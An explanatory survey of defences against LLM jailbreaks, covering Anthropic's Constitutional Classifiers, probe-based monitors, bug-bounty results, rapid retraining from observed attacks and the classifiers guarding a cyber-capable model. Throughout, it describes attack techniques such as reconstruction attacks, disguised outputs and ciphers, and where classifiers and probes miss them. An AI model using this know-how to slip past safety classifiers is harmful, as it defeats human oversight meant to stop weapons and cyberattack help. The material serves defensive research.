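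Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It relied on bounties, monitoring and quick retraining, as well as the classifiers, to keep those periods short.

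## The rebuilt Constitutional Classifiers, 2026

Retraining a classifier on new attacks only helps if its input contains enough information to recognise them. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately, and further testing exposed two kinds of attack that exploited this. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful request through a longer, innocent-looking text and has the model piece it together, so the request never appears whole in the input. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that only a reader who also has the prompt can understand it.

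A classifier that sees only the output can't decode an answer when the key is in the prompt, however many examples it is trained on. Dinan and colleagues' filter had similar trouble with insults that depended on an earlier message. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore changed what the classifiers read and how they worked together, but still trained them mainly on synthetic data.

These attacks also make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right when asked normally, 49% under one attack that combined fragments with a disguised answer, and 32.3% under another. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the second attack left the model not much better than chance, while the first preserved considerably more of its ability. The researchers expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

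### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The main repair was an exchange classifier, which evaluates an answer together with its prompt. It first reads the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. Then, as the main model writes, it reads each new batch of tokens in the context of the prompt and the answer so far. The system stores its earlier processing to avoid rereading the prompt each time.

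This helps with both weaknesses. The model often has to reassemble a scattered request before answering it, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that the input classifier was trained on. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the instructions for disguising it.

For the exchange classifier, the researchers used their standard input classifier, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku fine-tuned on synthetic data, and ran it on the response as well as the prompt. They didn't train it specially for this task, so new training examples explain little of any improvement. Model size may explain some of it, because the old output classifier was smaller. Using the larger model to check responses raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%.

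Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then paid people to attack both designs, with each threshold set to refuse 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. Participants looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

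### A cheap first stage

To bring the cost down, the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one. The small one reads everything, and the large one reads only what the small one flags. If the two stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the first escalates a fraction f of traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

On the same traffic, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage's compute, c₂, is set to 1, the cascade's total is 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The whole system used less than a fifth of the compute of the single exchange classifier, partly because of the cascade and partly because a newer second-stage classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, cut compute to a third by itself.

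The first stage can flag a tenth of all traffic because flagged traffic goes to the second stage for another check instead of being refused outright. But an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had pointed this out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which tested an earlier two-stage design. On their fixed test set, the two stages together sometimes did slightly better than the stronger classifier alone, because the first stage screened out more false alarms than real attacks. They warned that this advantage might disappear once people searched for prompts that reliably fooled the first stage.

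In the 2026 cascade, the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data. A new attack might still score below that threshold.

### Probes inside the guarded model

The final version replaced the small first-stage classifier with something much cheaper. As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers, called activations, at every token. The system normally discards them afterwards. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes the activations a_t at token t, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds the results:

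z_t = v · a_t + b.

Here v holds the weights and b is a constant. A sigmoid function σ turns z_t into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already done most of the work. In the researchers' example, a probe that reads every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

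The team made two changes to the way probes learn. They averaged z_t over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't set off an alarm. And they weighted the training penalty towards the tokens with the highest averaged scores z̄_t:

L = Σ w_t × L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s).

As before, y is the label for the whole exchange and L_BCE is the cross-entropy penalty. The sum in the second formula runs over every scored position s in the exchange.

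Suppose a probe scores three positions in an answer −3, −3 and +3. The last position gets 99.5% of the weight. If the answer is harmful, the penalty is only 0.06, compared with 2.05 if all three positions counted equally. The probe can therefore rate the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless, which the 2025 training method penalised. If the answer is harmless, the +3 is a confident false alarm, and the weighting raises the penalty from 1.05 to 3.03.

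When the system is running, it replaces the 16-token average with a moving average that requires it to remember only one number.

Researchers dispute whether probes are harder or easier to attack than separate classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had thought probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. They hadn't tested this.

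Google DeepMind's researchers also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their results give some support to the more cautious view. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier. All of them read only the user's side of the conversation. The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks missed, and the last two the share of harmless material wrongly flagged.

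| Classifier | Attacks in very long prompts | Public jailbreaks | Newly written disguises | Very long harmless prompts | Harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99% | 70% | 48% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 2% | 3% | 14% | 14% | 75% |
| Google's selected probe | 3% | 2% | 42% | 1% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 9% | 21% | 0.7% | 20% |

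Averaging scores over a very long prompt hides a short harmful passage. Taking the highest value of a moving average solves that problem, but it gives a long harmless conversation many chances to produce one high value. The selected probe uses learned weights to combine scores within short windows, then takes the highest result. It was trained only on shorter prompts but worked well on long ones.

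The selected probe missed fewer public jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash but twice as many of the new disguises. A developer who tested only on public jailbreaks would have picked the probe, the weaker of the two against new attacks. Even the new disguises were a fairly mild test, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each in one attempt, with no feedback from the classifier. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

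Defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, which makes cyberattacks especially hard to classify, so Anthropic's probes may well do better on weapons. The Google study does support combining a probe with a language model. When the probe sent about 8% of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

### Seven thousand exchanges written by people

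Before putting a probe into the final system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get information about weapons. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The best probe, which read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, let about 1.4% of the attacks through. It did better than the small first-stage classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions.

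Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than pairing the two separate classifiers, even though that pair used more compute. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did, so each could make up for more of the other's mistakes. All three had learned from much the same examples. The difference again came from their inputs, since the probe used the model's activations and the others used the text.

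These classifiers were evaluated on a static test set, and some details of the evaluation may have made them look better than they are. The team chose the weighting for each pair using the same exchanges on which they reported results, although a simple average was nearly as good for the probe and the Haiku classifier. They counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if the harmful part had already appeared. They also truncated exchanges at 20,000 tokens, which excluded the very long contexts on which some of Google's probes failed.

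The researchers used only exchanges from "red-teamers whose exchanges were never used for classifier training". Separating red-teamers this way is good practice because a filter can learn the habits of particular writers, as Vidgen and colleagues' filter did. It doesn't separate techniques, though, because two people can use the same one.

The wording also implies that other red-teamers' exchanges did go into training. That matters a lot for judging whether synthetic data was enough, but the paper gives few details. It describes the training data for the first two systems as synthetic and says that the later ones used the team's standard pipeline. It doesn't say how many human exchanges were used, which classifiers were trained on them, or whether they went in directly or served as examples for generating synthetic ones. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report describes one possible route,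 in which a language model writes variations on jailbreaks that people have reported. Neither document says that the 2026 classifiers were trained this way.

The rebuilt system therefore doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic training. An earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues comes closer, because all of its roughly 70,000 training prompts were machine-written. It tested the classifiers on a mixture of about 4,000 machine-altered prompts and 2,500 that people had written during the first bug bounty. Probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. But the bug bounty participants had been attacking different classifiers and didn't know about the probes.

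Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recommend regular human red teaming in addition to synthetic tests. They warn that a developer who relies on synthetic tests alone can end up with classifiers that fit only a limited set of cases.

### Four systems under live attack

In the final system, a probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision on an escalated exchange depends on both scores:

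0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

A suspicious score from the probe therefore still counts after escalation, so an attacker has to lower the combined score. An attacker who fooled the probe completely would still get past the system, because the exchange would never reach the classifier.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The table compares the system with the three earlier designs. The intervals are calculated from the published counts, and computation is given relative to that of the first system.

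| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Time to discover | Computation | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 27 hours, mean of four universal jailbreaks | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 100 hours, one universal jailbreak | 150% | 0.038% |
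| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 33 hours, mean of all five | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 30 hours, the only one | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses much less computation than the 2025 version. Anthropic reports that it uses about 1% as much computation as running Claude Opus 4, while the 2025 version used 23.7% as much as the model it guarded.

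Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic reported an 87% drop, from 0.38% of queries to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the version that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025, which used different thresholds. The version of the old design in the table refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. Even so, the final system refused only one query in 2,000, and some of the refused queries were presumably real attacks.

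### Do the counts show that the final system is more robust?

The vulnerability rate fell by almost three quarters between the first system and the last, but the final figure rests on a single discovery. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found in q thousand queries follows a Poisson distribution. With a rate of r per thousand, the chance of finding exactly n is

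(rq)^n × e^(−rq) / n!.

At the first system's rate of 0.0187 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 on average. The chance of finding one or none would then be e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7), or about 12%. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate raises it to about 15%. A result this good could easily have been luck, and the two systems' 95% intervals overlap between 0.010 and 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

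Pooling the systems gives slightly better evidence for the exchange design. The three systems that read the prompt and answer together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 0.008 per thousand, less than half the rate for separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally robust, a gap this large in favour of the exchange design would occur by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. This is suggestive, and there is good reason to expect the effect. However, the calculation treats every discovery as independent, and one participant can submit several related attacks, which would make the true uncertainty wider.

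The campaigns also differed in ways the intervals don't account for. The guarded models changed, as the table shows, though the researchers doubt this mattered much because the classifiers had provided most of the protection in earlier tests. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions for the last two systems. Some questions in the 2024 bounty had been much easier to get answers to than others, so the new questions could have raised or lowered the rate substantially.

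Other changes probably helped the attackers. The maximum reward rose to $35,000, detailed answers earned a bonus, and participants got the old questions and grading lists to practise on. If these changes made people more effective, the true improvement is larger than the difference in counts. But the new scheme paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged a few reports that would have counted as high-risk. The researchers also counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so a system's refusals affected whose queries were included.

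Discovery times are also inconclusive. The researchers note that the final system had the longest minimum time of the four, 30 hours. But the minimum of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time, even if the systems are equally hard to beat. If times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, for example, the quickest of 13 would average a little over two hours. The means in the table cover different kinds of attack, and participants reported their own hours. The 100 hours for the exchange classifier is impressive but comes from one person, and the cascade that came next had a mean of 33 hours.

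### Attackers outside the bounty

The table omits some of the most capable attackers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Within the bounty, no single attack on the cascade drew answers to all eight questions that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's, so a developer relying on the bounty alone could have concluded that the cascade had no universal jailbreak.

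The researchers make the stronger claim that no attack in the bounty answered all eight questions against the final system, even at half the detail. They report no results from outside experts attacking it. Anthropic says nobody has yet discovered a universal jailbreak, but given the cascade's history, that reflects who had been looking as much as how well the classifiers work.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a later paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes what the institute believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The paper advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone.

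Judging by the bounty figures, such monitoring would probably have many queries to examine. Participants sent the final system about 114 queries an hour on average. At that rate, the 30 hours spent finding its one high-risk vulnerability would amount to roughly 3,400 queries, and the classifiers presumably blocked many of them before one strategy worked.

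## Retraining a guard model from a few observed attacks

A developer who discovers a jailbreak of a guarded model usually has only one or a few examples of the attack, not the thousands that Lowd and Meek used to retrain their spam filters. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could make up the shortfall by turning one observed jailbreak into many. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken some of the best new defences within hours of release. They argued that developers should plan to notice new jailbreaks and block them quickly instead of hoping for an unbeatable guard.

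### From one example to a thousand variants

Peng and colleagues call their method jailbreak proliferation. They gave a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, one successful jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the strategy behind the example, then wrote a new prompt that applied the same strategy to the new request. The researchers did this 1,000 times per strategy, using many harmful requests, so that the guard would learn to recognise the strategy on any topic.

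They then fine-tuned an input guard, Llama Guard 2, on the 5,000 to 6,000 resulting attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat. They reset its threshold so that the system refused the same share of prompts as before. Otherwise, the guard could have caught more attacks simply by flagging more prompts overall.

The experiment covered six strategies from published research, including ciphers, conversations that approach a forbidden topic gradually, and prompts that hide a harmful request inside an ordinary task. Programs ran the attacks against GPT-4o and two smaller open models. Peng and colleagues also made a variant of each strategy, for example by changing the cipher, to imitate an attacker who adapts to a new defence.

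Fine-tuning on one observed example per strategy cut the attack success rate by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on the original strategies and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on the altered versions. Across both sets, about 1.3% of attacks still succeeded. If original and altered attacks were equally successful before retraining, their starting rate would have been about 38%, and altered attacks would still succeed about 2.4% of the time afterward. At that rate, an attacker making independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding within 28 tries.

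Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the researchers filled the training set with copies of the observed examples instead, 12% of attacks succeeded, about nine times as many as with the variants. Using the strongest model to write the variants, rather than the weakest, reduced the success rate by about a further 40%, though not every step up in capability helped.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching patterns to catch each attack and its variants. These patterns cut the success of the original strategies more than 15-fold but did considerably worse on the altered versions. The patterns match particular wording, which an attacker can change.

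Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly with the fine-tuned guard. But the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, which the researchers think partly explains the small increase. Refusals might have risen more for customers whose prompts look unlike WildChat's.

### What the experiment left untested

Peng and colleagues tested the retrained guard on a static set of altered attacks. They chose the alterations themselves, without using what the guard blocked to guide them, so nobody adapted attacks to the updated guard. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the retraining works might design strategies to exploit it.

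The altered attacks also belonged to families that the guard had just trained on, so a 15-fold reduction on a new cipher is weak evidence of how well the guard would handle an attack that uses no cipher. Lucas and colleagues' malware detectors had the same limitation.

Some of the variants were faulty too. In one, a request for bomb-making instructions had become a request for a device that warns neighbours of an emergency. The guard still trained on such text as an attack, which could teach it to block harmless questions. Mazza and Levi's panel of judge models might have caught this, but would have made the process somewhat slower.

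### Ten months of jailbreaks that people wrote

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, used more realistic attacks. Its dataset combined 3,900 jailbreak prompts, based on ones people had shared online between February and December 2023, with 19,650 harmless prompts from the same months. A detector trained on the first month's data and not retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

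They then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels. With the false-positive rate held at 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the period, compared with about 4% for the detector that was never retrained. Having people label every prompt did not improve the results.

This success is surprising because self-labelling quickly went wrong for the malware detector DroidEvolver. Piet and colleagues attribute it to slow drift. Each week's detector still recognised nearly all of the next week's jailbreaks, so the labels used for retraining contained few mistakes. The method worked much less well when they started with only one week of human-labelled data. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught in that case, at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

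| Retraining | With the detector's own labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Every month | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every week | 97.3% | 99.8% |

Retraining monthly on its own labels did almost nothing for a detector with a weak start, while human labels worked well on any schedule.

Piet and colleagues built their dataset in a way that probably makes drift look slower than it is. They made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining just 76 templates, sampled by popularity, with different harmful requests, so most of these prompts repeat a template that has already appeared. People do copy popular jailbreaks in this way, so the result is more relevant to attacks that spread on forums than to attacks that one person keeps secret. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it.

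The detector caught 10% of the prompts that drew harmful answers in one kind of automated attack and 14% in another, both of which were also absent from the dataset. Further rounds of training on its own verdicts would have reinforced these misses.

### Generating attacks before anyone uses them

Other researchers have tried to train a model on new attacks before anyone uses them. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained a generator and a guard called DuoGuard against each other. The generator rewrites labelled examples, including harmless ones, so that the guard will misclassify them. The guard then trains on its mistakes. Their aim is

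min over θ, max over φ of E[−log p_θ(y | x′)] − β × D(φ, ref).

Here θ and φ are the parameters of the guard and the generator, x′ is a text the generator generates, and y is its intended label. The first term is the guard's average error, which the generator is trained to raise and the guard is trained to lower. D measures how far the generator has moved from the language model it started as, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

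Deng and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the two models converge to an equilibrium in which neither can do better by changing alone. But this equilibrium only covers attacks that the generator is likely to write. Its best reply to a given guard is to write each text with a probability proportional to

p_ref(x′) × [1 / p_θ(y | x′)]^(1/β),

where p_ref is the probability that the starting model would have written it. Suppose β is 1, and the starting model would write a certain trick once in a billion texts. If the guard is 99% sure of the wrong answer, the generator becomes at most 100 times as likely to write that trick, or once in ten million texts. The guard will probably never train on it. A person only has to think of it once.

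The generator wrote eight versions of each example, and the team added those that the guard got wrong to the training data. This selects for mislabeled examples. If rewriting makes a harmful request harmless, the guard is right to allow it, but the program still labels the request harmful and counts the guard's answer as a mistake. Hartvigsen and colleagues had the same problem when they set GPT-3 against a hate-speech detector, and Deng and colleagues added filtering to limit it.

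The resulting guard had an average F1 score of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for a version of Llama Guard 16 times its size. About 60% of that lead came from one benchmark, and Llama Guard did better on two others. The first round of generated data helped most in German and Spanish, which had made up only about a tenth of the original training data. The generator seems to have helped largely by filling gaps in language coverage, so these results provide little evidence about new jailbreak tactics.

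Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, searched for gaps more directly with a method called IMAGINE, which uses a language model to represent each text as a point, with similar texts close together. They first trained a generator to hide harmful requests in innocent-looking scenarios. Over six rounds, they then trained further generators to write texts that stayed on the harmful topic but landed far from those of earlier rounds. They used the texts to train the main model to refuse, so their results are only indirect evidence about separate guard models.

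Adding the generated texts to an existing safety dataset cut the success of one automated attack on the open model Qwen2.5 from 100% to 10%, but another attack, which hides requests in ordinary tasks, still succeeded 82% of the time. The generated texts themselves worked as attacks on only 8% to 20% of tries, depending on the model. As with Lucas and colleagues' altered malware, training examples could help without being strong attacks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generated texts may lack the complexity and variety of real ones.

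*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer generator-and-guard loop that puts harmless prompts through the same disguises as harmful ones. A guard trained on both can't treat the disguise as proof of harm. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks and let through nearly all the harmless prompts in standard tests.

| Study | Source of new training examples | Tested on |
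|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Variants of one observed attack per strategy | Six automated strategies and altered versions |
| Piet and colleagues | Each week's prompts, with the detector's own labels | Human-written jailbreaks from 2023, plus two automated attacks |
| Deng and colleagues | A generator trained against the guard | Six fixed benchmarks, some with human-written text |
| Liu and colleagues | Generators that look for gaps in the data | Five automated attacks |
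| Qi and colleagues | An automated attacker that keeps adding strategies | Nine fixed benchmarks |

None of these teams had people attack the retrained model, as Bartolo and colleagues had done for question answering in 2021.

### Releasing a new guard only if it passes a test

Retraining can make a guard worse at things it used to do well. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured some of this damage in *AdaptiveGuard*. Their small guard updates itself on prompts that lie far from its training data. On ten scripted kinds of jailbreak, it reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, each on a single prompt. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85% when the researchers updated only a small set of added weights, but was 80% when they updated every weight.

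Those scores show how much worse the guard became at handling ordinary prompts, but it is less certain how well it still detects older attacks. Yang and colleagues trained one guard on all ten attacks in turn and scored it on each attack right after training on it. It would have been fairer to score the guard on the first attack again after training it on the tenth.

The tests also included no harmless prompts in the formats that the attacks used. One attack translates requests into Zulu, so a guard that learned to block everything in Zulu would have scored perfectly on it. Developers who treat unfamiliar prompts as attacks risk blocking harmless requests written in an unusual way.

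A developer can check for such damage before it reaches customers. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* outlines a talk that Rajesh Khanna Bolloju prepared for October 2026 about a retraining loop with a release test. Automated attackers constantly test the live guard. Confirmed misses go into the next training set, along with harmless prompts that the guard wrongly blocked. The new guard replaces the old one only if it still catches enough attacks and its false positives stay within a fixed limit. Bolloju also warns that automated attackers report many failures that aren't real, and someone has to sort through them.

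The release test for a retrained guard needs a minimum detection rate for each attack family, because a gain on one family can hide a loss on another. Suppose a developer keeps 50 test attacks from each of 20 families. After retraining, the guard catches 45 attacks from the newest family, up from 10, but only 20 from an old family, down from 49. If results for the other families don't change, the total rises by six, and the guard would pass a test of overall detection even though it now misses more than half of the attacks from the old family.

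The false-positive test needs many harmless prompts. If the limit is 0.1%, a guard tested on 1,000 prompts passes with at most one false alarm. A guard with a true false-positive rate of 0.3% would average three false alarms but still pass about 20% of the time. With 10,000 prompts and a limit of ten false alarms, the same guard would almost never pass.

Even a careful release test only checks for attacks the developer already knows about. It would also miss a weakness that an attacker had hidden in the model by poisoning its training data. *Rapid Poison* shows that such poisoning is possible with this kind of retraining.

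### How long an attack keeps working

Peng and colleagues measured how well a guard recovers once its developer has an example. An attacker can use a jailbreak from the moment it works until the new guard is running, so the period of exposure is

E = D + R,

where D is the delay before the developer finds an example and R is the time needed to retrain and release the guard. Here is an invented timeline:

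| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | An attacker finds a jailbreak that works |
| Sunday, 09:00 | A reviewer finds one successful use of it |
| Sunday, 11:00 | A language model has written variants, and reviewers have checked a sample |
| Sunday, 17:00 | Fine-tuning ends |
| Monday, 03:00 | The new guard passes its release test |
| Monday, 09:00 | The new guard is running everywhere |

The jailbreak worked for 168 hours, 144 before anyone noticed it and 24 during retraining. Halving the detection delay would reduce the exposure by 72 hours, or 43%, compared with 12 hours, or 7%, for halving the retraining time. Retraining only on a fixed weekly schedule would add another three and a half days on average.

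The detection delay depends on how often people use the attack. If they use it m times a day, and the developer notices each use with probability q, the average delay is about 1/(mq) days. Suppose q is 1%. A jailbreak shared on a forum and used 200 times a day goes unnoticed for about half a day on average. One that a single person uses five times a day goes unnoticed for about 20 days. If that person needs ten answers, they will have them in two days, with about a 10% chance that the developer has noticed.

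Retraining from a few examples is therefore much better suited to jailbreaks that spread than to those an attacker keeps private. Peng and colleagues say the method works best when each failure does little harm and an attacker needs a long series of answers, but may be inadequate when one answer could cause a disaster. They recommend bug bounties so that friendly attackers find and report jailbreaks first.

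Better monitoring would raise q, and Piet and colleagues built a second detector to provide it. When a prompt draws a harmful answer, the detector replaces the harmful request with ten others and sends the resulting prompts to a model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the original prompt is probably a universal jailbreak, even if its wording is unfamiliar. The detector caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two automated attacks that the self-trained detector had mostly missed. It also flagged 1% of harmless prompts, so the researchers suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to label training data automatically.

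Some newer defences shorten the other delay by skipping retraining. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a system that writes a rule about the method behind an observed attack and applies it to later prompts. In a test where attacks arrived in batches of 20, the system had useful rules after the first batch, and one rule could cover a whole family of attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that its system, which adds new attacks to a reference collection, detected 93.1% of attacks from their prompts alone. Both tests used known attack methods.

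Suppose attackers start looking for a new jailbreak only when the last one stops working, and finding it takes them T days. If the exposure lasts E days each time, a jailbreak is available for E / (E + T) of the time. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to keep this share between 10% and 20% for highly effective universal jailbreaks. The successful attackers in its public demonstration needed about 50 hours each, or a little over six working days. At that pace, an exposure of one day would give a share of 14%, and the seven days in the timeline would give 53%. Several skilled people working separately would probably find the next jailbreak sooner, so the developer would have to respond faster still.

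## Claude Fable 5 safeguards in public use, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning of a way around the classifiers, and Anthropic suspended it. While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique but also blocked more harmless requests than before. Fable 5 returned with the new classifier on July 1.

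### The model behind the classifiers

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of one model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at launch only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defending software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair shows that the safeguards had to restrict a model far better at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) than Claude Opus 4.8, which the public could already use. In a test on the Firefox browser, the model without safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

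The cyber classifiers have the same two stages as the rebuilt Constitutional Classifiers: a probe that screens everything and a language model that reviews what the probe flags. In most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8. A false alarm therefore gives the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so Anthropic could tolerate more false alarms. A blocked attacker may still get some help from Opus 4.8, but no more than they could have gotten before Fable 5 existed.

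On ExploitBench, another test of exploit writing, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns of a possible 300. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. That may be slightly too strong, because Fable 5, the more capable model, had usually worked on the problem for a while before the classifiers blocked it, and Opus 4.8 might be able to build on that work.

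Anthropic disclosed only the outline of the classifiers' training. It collected examples of prohibited cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, and then repeatedly added attacks generated by its automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because those would allow large-scale abuse. The description omits how many examples there were, who wrote the original exchanges, and what share was machine-generated.

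The classifiers learned at least partly from synthetic attacks, but their record can't show how a guard trained only on such attacks would perform. If the red-teamers attacked each new version of the classifiers, the method resembles the adversarial training that protected Lucas and colleagues' malware detectors much better than training on random alterations did.

### A margin of harmless requests

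Many cybersecurity tasks are "dual use", meaning that they help both attackers and defenders. In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spreading malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block |
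| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, investigating an incident | Allow |

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin amounts to a low threshold for blocking, and it also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve.

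Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, giving 0.9 to a request for ransomware, 0.5 to a request to look for common flaws in a program, and 0.1 to a request to fix a bug. If the classifier blocks requests above 0.8, a disguise that lowers scores by 0.15 gets the ransomware request through. If it blocks requests above 0.4, the same disguise only gets the flaw search through, which is much less dangerous. The lower threshold gives little protection, however, against a disguise that makes the ransomware request look like bug fixing. Some of the best attacks in Anthropic's 2024 bounty used disguises of that kind.

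Because of this margin, some users were switched to the weaker model. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), early data showed that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5's own answers, so up to one session in 20 included a switch. The rebuilt Constitutional Classifiers refused one query in 2,000, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5 also had new classifiers for biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model and advanced AI development.

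### Attacks before the launch

Most of Anthropic's tests used a set of attack tasks, such as creating ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so a failure would normally mean the safeguards had worked. In these tests, a universal jailbreak was one that unblocked most or all of the cyber tasks. The table gives the results Anthropic published at launch.

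| Attackers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
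| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one strategy | One Firefox exploit, plus several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

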